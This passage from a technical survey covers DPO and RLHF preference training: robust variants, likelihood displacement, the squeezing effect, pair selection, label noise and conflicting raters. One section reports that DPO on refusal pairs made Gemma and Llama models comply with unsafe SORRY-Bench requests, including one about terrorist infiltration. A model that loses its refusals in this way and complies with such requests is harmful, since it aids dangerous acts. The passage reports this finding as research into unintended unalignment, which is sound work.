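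Distributionally robust DPO has a similar limit. It minimizes the worst average loss over a set of similar datasets, rather than the average loss on the original dataset. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes two ways to define that set. One uses KL divergence and gives more weight to existing examples with a high loss, so it can't introduce a missing response. The other uses Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples would have to move to turn one dataset into another, so it can include altered examples near the originals. Whether these resemble the responses a policy will write depends on the chosen measure of distance, which may not match human ideas of similarity. Preparing for the worst case can also reduce average performance.

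TPO, a robust variant of DPO from October 2026, separates three kinds of change between training and use: a different mix of user groups, different prompts within a group, and different preferences between the same two responses. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) report that it performed better than or about as well as ordinary DPO and earlier robust versions under several such changes. They deliberately keep the distribution of response pairs unchanged because the offline dataset fixes it. TPO can therefore prepare a model for new users or new questions, but it adds nothing to keep the model from favoring *y*₃.

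RLHF is instead vulnerable to errors in the reward model's score for *y*₃, so a remedy can target that score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers a range of plausible scores around the reward model's estimate and seeks a policy that would not fall far short of the best choice under any of them. The method changes the reward signal and adds no explicit KL penalty. In the example with β = 0.1, lowering the score of *y*₃ by 0.5 would reduce its probability from 75% to 2%. The correction works only if the range is wide enough to include the true score, and comparisons between *y*₁ and *y*₂ alone can't show how wide it must be.

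## Why DPO can make preferred responses less likely

As the worked example showed, the DPO loss can fall even when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls more. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

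Probabilities add up to 1, so other responses must gain the probability that the pair loses. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The comparisons don't determine which responses gain, as in the example with *y*₃. That depends on the weights the responses share.

### How similar responses fall together

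Let *g_w* and *g_l* be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small DPO step moves the weights in the direction *g_w* − *g_l*, which changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle.$$

The squared length ‖*g_w*‖² measures how strongly the update directly raises the chosen response's probability. The inner product measures how much lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's. If the inner product is larger than the squared length, the chosen response becomes less likely. This can happen only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer. Unlikely responses tend to have longer gradients, so the risk is highest when the rejected response resembles the chosen one but is less probable.

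Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, in *Smaug* (2024), suggested that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that a few changes would turn one response into the other. Tokens before the first difference cancel out of the update, because they are the same tokens in the same context. Later tokens may also be the same, but they follow different contexts, so their contributions cancel only in part.

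Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even when each response is a single token. A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, and stores a vector *W* for each token. A token's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden embedding, and the softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction *W*_No − *W*_Never. This changes the score of every other token according to how well its vector aligns with that direction.

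Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for how negative a word is and one for how mild it is. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), a direction that favors mild words and disfavors negative ones. A step of size 0.5 in this direction changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −0.5, −1.5 and +1.5. If their probabilities were 60%, 20% and 20%, they become 28%, 3% and 69%. "No" is now about eight times as likely as "Never", up from three times, but the model usually answers "Yes".

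Training also adjusts the token vectors, which pushes the chosen token's probability up. Razin and colleagues prove that a single-token chosen response can't lose probability if the hidden embedding stays fixed and training uses only one preference pair.

To test this, they used prompts that ask whether the model would say a certain statement. They first fine-tuned three models to give one-word answers, then ran 100 DPO steps on a single prompt with one preference pair. They repeated this for ten prompts and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40.

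That reversal was brief. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to "no" with a space in front, a separate token with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues also report that the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39 when they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer it over "Yes". But this was the largest fall between any two steps, and by step 100 the probability of "Sure" was 0.86 higher than at the start. The experiment confirms that training on a single pair can briefly favor an opposite answer, but by the end the displacement was mostly benign or absent.

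Preference pairs can also interfere with each other. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one update on a single pair made the chosen response and others with similar meaning more likely. When training combined pairs from many prompts, the update for one pair also affected related responses in other pairs. The paper suggests this interference as a possible cause of displacement.

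### Pushing down responses that are already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain the problem through the downward push on the rejected response. Consider a single softmax in which each response *i* has its own adjustable score *s_i* and probability *p_i*. A step of size η that lowers the log-probability of the rejected response *l* changes the scores by

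$$\Delta s_l=-\eta(1-p_l),\qquad \Delta s_i=\eta\,p_i\quad\text{for every other response.}$$

Each of the other scores rises in proportion to the probability that the response already has. Ren and Sutherland call the result the squeezing effect, because probability concentrates on whatever the model already favors. The following figures apply one step with η = 1 to four responses:

| | A | B | C | D |
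|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 70% | 20% | 9% | 1% |
| After pushing down D | 80.3% | 13.9% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| After pushing down A | 59.5% | 28.0% | 11.3% | 1.2% |

D started with a probability of only 1%, but pushing it down lowered the combined probability of B and C by more than nine percentage points. If B was the chosen response, it became less likely. Pushing down A, the most likely response, made all the others more likely.

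DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which exactly cancels the squeezing in a single softmax, as in the earlier example with three responses. In longer responses, the chosen and rejected tokens have different contexts after the first token that differs, so the pushes act on different probability distributions and no longer cancel. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in this realistic case.

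Ren and Sutherland's experiments used Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They tracked the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both and several unrelated texts during DPO. All of these became less likely. To find what had gained probability, they took the model's most likely next token at each position of the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. SFT had raised the chosen responses by less, from −130 to −90. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability on the most likely tokens could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

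On this account, squeezing should be stronger when people or other models wrote the rejected responses, since the policy usually gives those responses low probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives this as a reason why on-policy DPO often does better. It also suggests training the model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely. Ren and Sutherland compared this with SFT on the chosen responses alone. Before DPO, the model trained on both won 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

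### When training to refuse reduced refusals

The most harmful case of displacement that Razin and colleagues found occurred even with on-policy responses. They trained on 85% of 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two answers to every prompt. A judge model identified the refusals, which counted as better than other answers, and a reward model broke ties.

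DPO on these pairs reduced Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. In one example from *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), Gemma at first refused to explain how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency, but complied after DPO.

The models already refused most of the prompts, so both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another made both less likely and harmful answers more likely. Razin and colleagues used the highest of five learning rates at which the loss still fell, so a lower rate might have had a smaller effect.

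To find the responsible pairs, they developed the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let *H_w* be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings at each token of the chosen response, and *H_l* the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

This score is the earlier gradient comparison with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients, so a high score predicts that the chosen response will become less likely. The exact theory weights each pair of tokens differently, and about 30% of the weights are negative, but the score sets them all to 1.

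The approximation worked well on ordinary chat data. Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES score and trained three models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The likelihood of chosen responses fell most in the highest-scoring groups and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance did not predict the falls. This counts against Pal and colleagues' explanation, though chat data may contain few pairs that differ by only a token or two.

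The CHES score partly measures length, because pairs with a longer rejected response tend to score higher. For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues therefore normalized for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, or about 18 pairs per model. They also tried adding an SFT term to the loss, and training on pairs in which human raters labeled exactly one response a refusal.

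| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

Filtering made the model refuse more often even though the chosen responses still became less likely, so other refusals must have become more likely. The benefit disappeared when Razin and colleagues kept much more than 15% of the pairs. IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two responses, also produced displacement, so the cause isn't specific to the DPO loss.

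### When the fall is harmless

A policy can improve by moving probability from the dataset's preferred responses to better ones. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies with the IPO loss on four preference datasets, using either the fixed pairs (offline) or fresh samples ranked by a preference model (online). The dataset's preferred responses became less likely in both cases, and more sharply so offline. Yet both methods could improve the policies' output, online training more than offline.

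Some decline follows from the mathematics if the reference model already reproduces the distribution of chosen responses. The average log-ratio on new responses from that distribution is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[h_{\pi}(x,y)\big]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\le 0.$$

Any change to the policy, including a good one, makes this average negative. But if the reference model wrote both responses in each pair and a labeler picked the better one, the chosen responses are not a typical sample of the model's output, and their average can rise while that of the rejected ones falls. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that used the negative average to conclude that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely, which is too strong. That argument fits best when developers have fine-tuned the reference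 model on the chosen responses.

Some reports of displacement use a looser definition. When *ACPO* (2026) used DPO to train models that handle both images and text, the implicit reward of chosen responses rose and then declined to about +2, while that of rejected responses fell to −25. The paper presents this as likelihood displacement, but a positive implicit reward means the chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference model.

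### Keeping the chosen response likely

The simplest fix is to add an SFT term, −λ log π_θ(*y_w* | *x*), to the loss. The idea is as old as DPO. Liu and colleagues describe two early alternatives to RLHF, SLiC-HF and RRHF, that combined a ranking loss with imitation of a good response. But as Tang and colleagues point out, the chosen response may be poor, in which case the SFT term trains the model to write poor responses.

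DPO-Positive, the method that Pal and colleagues proposed, instead applies a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. It replaces the margin inside σ with

$$\beta\big[h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)-\lambda\max\big(0,-h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)\big)\big].$$

In the earlier example, log-ratios of 2 and −3 gave the same DPO loss as −1 and −6. With λ = 5, the loss for the first pair is still 0.474, but the loss for the second rises to 0.693, its value before training.

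Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, examine the KL penalty as a source of the problem. They prove that the same DPO loss follows from a flawed version of the RLHF objective that penalizes drift only on the compared responses. In this version, the penalty for a response whose probability is *t* times its reference value is proportional to *t* log *t*, which is smallest at *t* = 1/e, or about 37%. If some uncompared response scores at least as high as the compared ones, the optimal policy lowers the probability of every compared response to that fraction of its reference value or less. They derive their SquaredPO loss from the penalty (log *t*)²/2, which is smallest at *t* = 1, when the probability is unchanged. When they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarize Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed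 about as well as DPO.

Other methods keep the DPO loss but change how the model is trained on it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that pushing down rejected responses causes squeezing by amplifying errors in directions where the loss curves sharply. It therefore uses an optimizer that penalizes sharp curvature.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted UltraFeedback pairs by the gap between the two responses' ratings and found that DPO worked worse on pairs with smaller gaps. Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO on the clearer pairs and then SFT on the chosen responses of the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5. It outperformed DPO and several variants on three chat benchmarks. Avoiding displacement may not explain the whole gain, because a small rating gap can also mean that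 the label is unreliable.

Preventing displacement doesn't necessarily make a better model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) added an SFT term to a version of DPO and found that the likelihood of chosen responses declined little, but it did not test whether the likelihood would have declined without the term. It also cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat ordinary DPO after a correction for multiple tests.

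The push against rejected responses may also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measured the effects of this push and the push toward chosen responses separately. The push against rejected responses hindered improvement early in training, but later it affected the model's behavior outside the training distribution, which may help explain why DPO generalizes better than SFT. A fix that removed this push entirely could lose that advantage.

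## Pair quality, wrong labels and disagreement between raters

Two responses may have similar ratings because both are excellent, because both are poor, or because the ratings are wrong. People who call preference data "high quality" often conflate four properties: how good the chosen response is, how much better it is than the rejected one, whether the label picks the right one, and whether raters agree about it. These properties can vary independently. For example, two bad answers can differ widely in quality and be labeled correctly, and raters can split evenly over two excellent ones.

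### Better chosen responses or wider gaps

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* varied the quality of chosen and rejected responses separately. Its experiments used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model based on Llama 3.1, and 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback. A reward model sorted five responses to each prompt into tiers from best to worst, and DPO then trained the model on different pairings of tiers. Before DPO, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 12.7%.

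| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the rejected response moved the win rate by 2.9 points at most, while changing the chosen response moved it by 10.7. A smaller dataset, with 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, showed the same asymmetry. On that dataset, low-tier chosen responses also lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, from 74.3% to 66.5%. The score was 72.3% when the best response was chosen over the worst.

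Changing a tier also changes the gap, so another experiment changed only the rejected responses. Widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 points on the reward model's scale raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. With a different set of chosen responses, widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same raised the win rate by 7 to 9 percentage points. The paper also reports gains of 3.0 to 4.6 percentage points from a wider gap, but the wide-gap pairs in that comparison also had better chosen responses.

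The paper supports this result with a formula. Suppose the chosen responses follow a distribution π_w, the rejected ones follow π_l, and the two responses in a pair are independent draws. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If β = 1 and the reference model wrote the rejected responses, π_l cancels π_ref and the best policy reproduces the chosen responses. The paper concludes that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve.

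### Weak pairs can improve a stronger model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn to give better responses than either one in its training pairs. They hypothesize that the difference in quality between the two responses (the delta) can be enough to learn from, even when imitating the chosen responses would make the model worse.

Their main experiment also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response, the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one, and no judge checked individual pairs. The 8B model averaged 57.2 before DPO across 11 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and chat, and the 3B model averaged 57.5. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which used responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge, raised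 it to 63.0. Even pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B Qwen models raised it to 59.3, although the 1.5B model itself averaged only 45.8.

Another experiment compared DPO with imitation of the same weak responses. Geng and colleagues kept only the UltraFeedback responses from models weaker than Llama 3.2 3B. SFT on the chosen responses lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average score across eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

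The formula above, which the ceiling argument relies on, also predicts this. Suppose the reference model answers correctly 80% of the time, the chosen responses are correct 60% of the time and the rejected ones 50%. Imitating the chosen responses would lower accuracy toward 60%. But the odds of a correct answer are 1.5 times as high among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, and DPO multiplies the reference model's odds by 1.5 to the power 1/β. When β = 1, the odds rise from 4 to 6, or 86% accuracy. When β = 0.1, they rise to about 231, or 99.6% accuracy. The quality of the chosen responses therefore sets a ceiling only in special cases, such as when β = 1 and the reference model wrote the rejected responses.

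DPO extrapolates undesirable features in the same way. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to prefer responses with three bold section headings over responses with two. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings per response. SFT on the three-heading responses lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO raised it to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. DPO with the preference reversed gave an average of 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings gave 6.1, close to the original.

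Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a linear student classifier that learns from two weaker teachers. Training moves the student toward the better teacher and away from the worse one, so errors the teachers share cancel. When there are many features, the remaining errors are mostly unrelated to the student's own. The student therefore improves for a while, but too much training makes it copy the teachers' errors. The useful part of each update also shrinks as the student approaches the correct answer.

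A ceiling does appear if the rejected responses keep coming from the current policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tested this with fixed chosen responses and found almost the same results as SFT on the chosen responses alone, with AlpacaEval win rates of 37.6% and 35.8%. As the policy becomes more like the source of the chosen responses, the difference within each pair disappears, leaving no signal for further improvement. In fixed pairs, the difference remains however much the policy changes.

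The two studies are therefore mostly compatible. Weak pairs also helped in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, where pairing low-tier responses with the worst ones doubled the AlpacaEval win rate. Better chosen responses raised the win rate further, up to the best tier, while scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, stayed between 78.6% and 80.4%. Geng and colleagues also found that the quality of chosen responses mattered, but only until those responses came from a model about as good as the one being trained. Beyond that, better responses added little to the average over 11 benchmarks. How much a better chosen response adds may depend on the ability being tested.

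Geng and colleagues also found that performance rose with the average quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then leveled off. They trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* may have found such small effects because even its narrow gaps were past the point where performance levels off, though the two rating scales aren't comparable.

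Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the model worse than before training. All these responses came from models much stronger than the 8B model being trained, and both the chosen and the rejected ones became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO was making good behavior less likely. A narrow gap in quality can therefore be harmful as well as uninformative when both responses in a pair are good.

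### Choosing the rejected response

Developers often pair the highest-scoring of several sampled responses with the lowest-scoring, as in online DPO. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that raising the number of samples from 5 to 200 brought no steady improvement and sometimes lowered performance, even though more samples should give a better chosen response and a wider gap between the two scores.

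To find out why, they took 200 responses to each prompt and selected seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. Results were usually best when the preferred response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected response was two below. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this gave a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than the usual method. Pairing responses two and one standard deviations above the mean gave only 34.6%.

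Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as possible overfitting. The lowest-scoring of 200 responses is also likely to be a failure that the model rarely produces, so rejecting it teaches the model little about its common mistakes. Lowering the probability of already unlikely responses can also cause the squeezing effect.

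In practice, Xiao and colleagues pair the best response in the full sample, as the chosen one, with the worst of five random responses, as the rejected one. With this method, more samples did improve performance, up to a point. They describe the worst of five as a substitute for a response two standard deviations below the mean, but in a normal distribution it averages only about 1.2 below. Avoiding the extreme therefore probably matters more than hitting an exact point.

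None of the 21 pairings, including those with narrow gaps, left any of the four models worse than it started. Each model wrote its own responses in this experiment, whereas the harmful pairs in Geng and colleagues' experiment came from much stronger models.

Deleting narrow-gap pairs can remove much of a dataset. According to Pang and colleagues, about half the pairs in UltraFeedback have ratings less than one point apart. They found that DPO did better when it was trained on wide-gap pairs first and narrower ones later than when the order was random.

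### What a bare comparison leaves out

A label that only names the better response doesn't show how good either response is. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two small examples. In one, a response rated 9 out of 10 is preferred to a response rated 8, and the policy that minimizes the DPO loss never writes the response rated 8. In the other, responses rated 9 and 1 are each preferred to a response rated 0. Any split of probability between the first two minimizes the loss, so the policy may usually write the response rated 1.

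Zhang and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids these problems because it trains the policy with an explicit reward. This is true if developers use the judge's ratings as the reward. But if they fit a reward model only to the same comparisons, without the ratings, RLHF has the same problem, because the comparisons don't show that the response rated 9 is better than the one rated 1.

Their remedy is to put the ratings in the prompt. A pair of responses rated 9 and 8 becomes two training examples. The response rated 9 is the chosen one when the prompt asks for a score of 9, and the response rated 8 is the chosen one when the prompt asks for a score of 8. After training, users ask for a response with a score of 10. This method improved DPO's results on instruction-following benchmarks for several models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

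### Removing pairs from a safety dataset

An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how the choice of pairs can improve a model on one goal while making it worse on another. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons in which labelers judged helpfulness and safety separately and also marked each response as safe or unsafe. They combined these judgments into one preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise.

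Llama 2 7B was first fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then trained with DPO. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above it. Helpfulness is a reward model's score relative to Beaver, a model released by the developers of SafeRLHF.

| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO on all pairs | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Extra SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses before DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
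| Pairs of two unsafe responses removed | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Pairs of two safe responses removed | 95.8% | −2.86 |

The extra SFT brought the reference model closer to the source of the pairs and improved both measures. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a smaller distribution shift, though the SFT also directly taught the model to write safe responses.

Removing the pairs of two unsafe responses improved both measures again. The labels on these pairs could be correct, since one harmful answer can be less harmful than another. But the DPO loss trains the model to favor the less harmful answer over the other, with no signal that both are unacceptable.

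Only the pairs of two safe responses favored helpfulness. Removing them left only pairs of one safe and one unsafe response, so the model became safer but much less helpful. Xu and colleagues conclude that removing noisy or controversial pairs can help DPO, but that removing too much good data is harmful. PPO avoided most of this trade-off. Starting from the Alpaca model, it reached a safety rate of 99.5% and a helpfulness score of +1.69, and the extra SFT raised these to 99.6% and +4.47.

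### Wrong labels

Labelers make mistakes, and some of their choices are close to guesses. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) model the two cases separately. In the first, each correct label flips with a fixed probability ε. In the second, the label follows the Bradley-Terry model with the score difference divided by a constant, so a larger constant moves the probability of each choice closer to 50%. They cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy.

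The effect of random flips is easy to calculate. If people truly prefer a response with probability *p*, the dataset shows a preference rate of

$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

With *p* = 0.95 and ε = 0.2, the observed rate is 0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77. The best-fitting margin is the log-odds of the observed rate, so it falls from 2.94 to 1.21, a loss of 59%. The loss is larger for clearer preferences:

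| True preference rate | Observed rate with 20% flips | True margin | Learned margin | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 41% |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 | 46% |
| 95% | 77% | 2.94 | 1.21 | 59% |
| 99.9% | 79.9% | 6.91 | 1.38 | 80% |

Random flips can't reverse a preference unless more than half the labels flip, but they make a near-unanimous judgment look much like a moderate one. RLHF's reward model fits the same preference rates with the same formula as DPO, so with unlimited data its margins shrink by the same amount. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) analyzes label noise in RLHF and DPO together. When scores are linear in known features, both methods reduce to estimating the weights of the same logistic regression.

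With limited data, noise also raises the chance of learning the wrong order. Im and Li derive a guarantee that covers DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC. They treat the network's internal representations of the prompts as two clusters, one for prompts where the first answer is better and one for prompts where the second is. If the clusters are tight and well separated, the trained model puts almost no new pairs in the wrong order, provided that

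$$\varepsilon\le \tfrac12-C\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}},$$

where *N* is the number of pairs and *C* is larger for looser clusters. Apart from the logarithm, tolerating 40% flips instead of 20% takes nine times as many pairs. The guarantee covers one-token responses and only the early part of training, before the loss has fallen far. Longer training gives the policy time to memorize wrong labels, which may explain why DPO's accuracy fell in the later passes of the LatentCP-DPO experiment.

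Geng and colleagues' results with weak pairs suggest that moderate label noise can be tolerable. They always labeled the larger model's response as better, which matched GPT-4o's judgment on only 80.5% of pairs. When GPT-4o relabeled the pairs, the trained model averaged 62.9 on the 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.4 under the original rule.

Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because more data doesn't average them out. Suppose a short response is better than a long one by 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so people would prefer it 62% of the time if they ignored length. If labelers unconsciously add 1 to the longer response's score, the short one wins only 38% of the time, and more labels strengthen the evidence for the wrong preference.

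A small β can turn a slight bias in the comparison data into a strong bias in the policy. Suppose 55% of chosen responses are long, compared with 45% of rejected ones. By the formula for π_DPO, training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a long response by about 55. If the reference model wrote long responses half the time, the trained policy would write them 98% of the time. RLHF fitted to the same pairs has the same optimum, so it has the same problem.

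Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, observed similar amplification in models that recommend products, which recommended popular items more often and obscure ones less often after DPO. They prove that when an incidental feature is more common in chosen responses, DPO gives it increasing weight during training. The resulting error grows with that weight and with how much the feature's distribution changes between training and use. Their method, CausalDPO, groups examples by inferred circumstances, such as a season or a sales campaign, and penalizes the model for behaving differently across groups. They report an average improvement of 17.17% across four measures. The method relies on the bias varying between groups, so it may not detect a bias that affects all the labels equally.

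### When every observed label agrees

Labels can also make a preference look more certain than it is. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a pair in which every available label favors the same response. This is always the case when each pair has only one label, as in most preference datasets. Even with three labels per pair, a response that people prefer 80% of the time receives all three labels 51% of the time.

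Unanimous labels make the best-fitting score difference infinite. In the optimal policy, the rejected response's odds against the chosen one equal their reference odds multiplied by

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the score difference is finite, a larger β keeps this factor closer to 1. For example, an observed preference rate of 99% gives a difference of 4.6, so the factor is about 1/99 when β = 1 and 10^−20 when β = 0.1. If the difference is infinite, the factor is zero for every β, so the rejected response gets zero probability however strong the KL penalty is meant to be, even if 20% of people would have preferred that response.

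Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace this to the way both methods value preferences. They write a general objective that maximizes the average of some increasing function Ψ of the preference probability, minus the KL penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO both correspond to

$$\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

This function has no upper limit. Raising a response's chance of winning from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets Ψ(*q*) = *q*, so no response can gain more than 1. For a labeled pair, the loss becomes

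$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(\beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-\beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)-\tfrac12\Big)^2.$$

Unlike the DPO loss, this loss has its minimum at a finite margin of one half. The corresponding shift in the log-ratio is 5 when β = 0.1 and 0.5 when β = 1, so β again controls how far the policy moves.

IPO also responds differently to random flips. If a fraction *p* of labels favors one response in an isolated pair, IPO's best margin is *p* − 1/2. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowers *p* from 0.95 to 0.77 and the margin from 0.45 to 0.27, a loss of 40%. Every other pair's margin also shrinks by 40%, so the ratio between the margins for clear and weak preferences stays the same, and a smaller β can offset the loss.

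A reward model can overfit in the same way, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues explain that this happens less in practice because developers regularize reward models and stop training them early. This underfitting keeps the scores finite, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to underfit.

This makes DPO more exposed, but an actual DPO run won't necessarily reach the extreme policy. Developers can stop DPO early too, and because the network shares its weights between pairs, a label on one prompt can offset a conflicting label on a similar prompt. A bounded loss doesn't solve every problem, since IPO also made chosen responses less likely in Razin and colleagues' experiments. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on simple bandit problems, in which a learner chooses among a few options, so their results don't show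 how much it helps a language model.

### Raters who want different things

Labels can also conflict without anyone making a mistake, because people want different things. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives each user a separate Bradley-Terry model. A user values each response *y* at a utility *u*(*y*) between 0 and 1 and prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ with probability σ(*k*[*u*(*y*₁) − *u*(*y*₂)]), where a larger *k* means more consistent choices. DPO and RLHF instead fit one set of scores to all users' comparisons.

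Suppose 70% of raters value response A at 0.2 and response B at 0, while the other 30% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average utility is 0.14 for A and 0.30 for B. But with *k* = 10, the majority picks A 88% of the time and the minority almost never does, so A wins 62% of all comparisons. The minority's preference is five times as strong, but this barely shows in the data because a rater can't pick B more than 100% of the time.

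Training then exaggerates the majority's lead. A win rate of 62% corresponds to a score difference of 0.475. If the reference model finds A and B equally likely, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 produces A 99% of the time. A larger β would keep the policy closer to an even split but also weaken preferences that everyone shares.

Gölz and colleagues measure this kind of loss by distortion, the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case. If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

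$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}},$$

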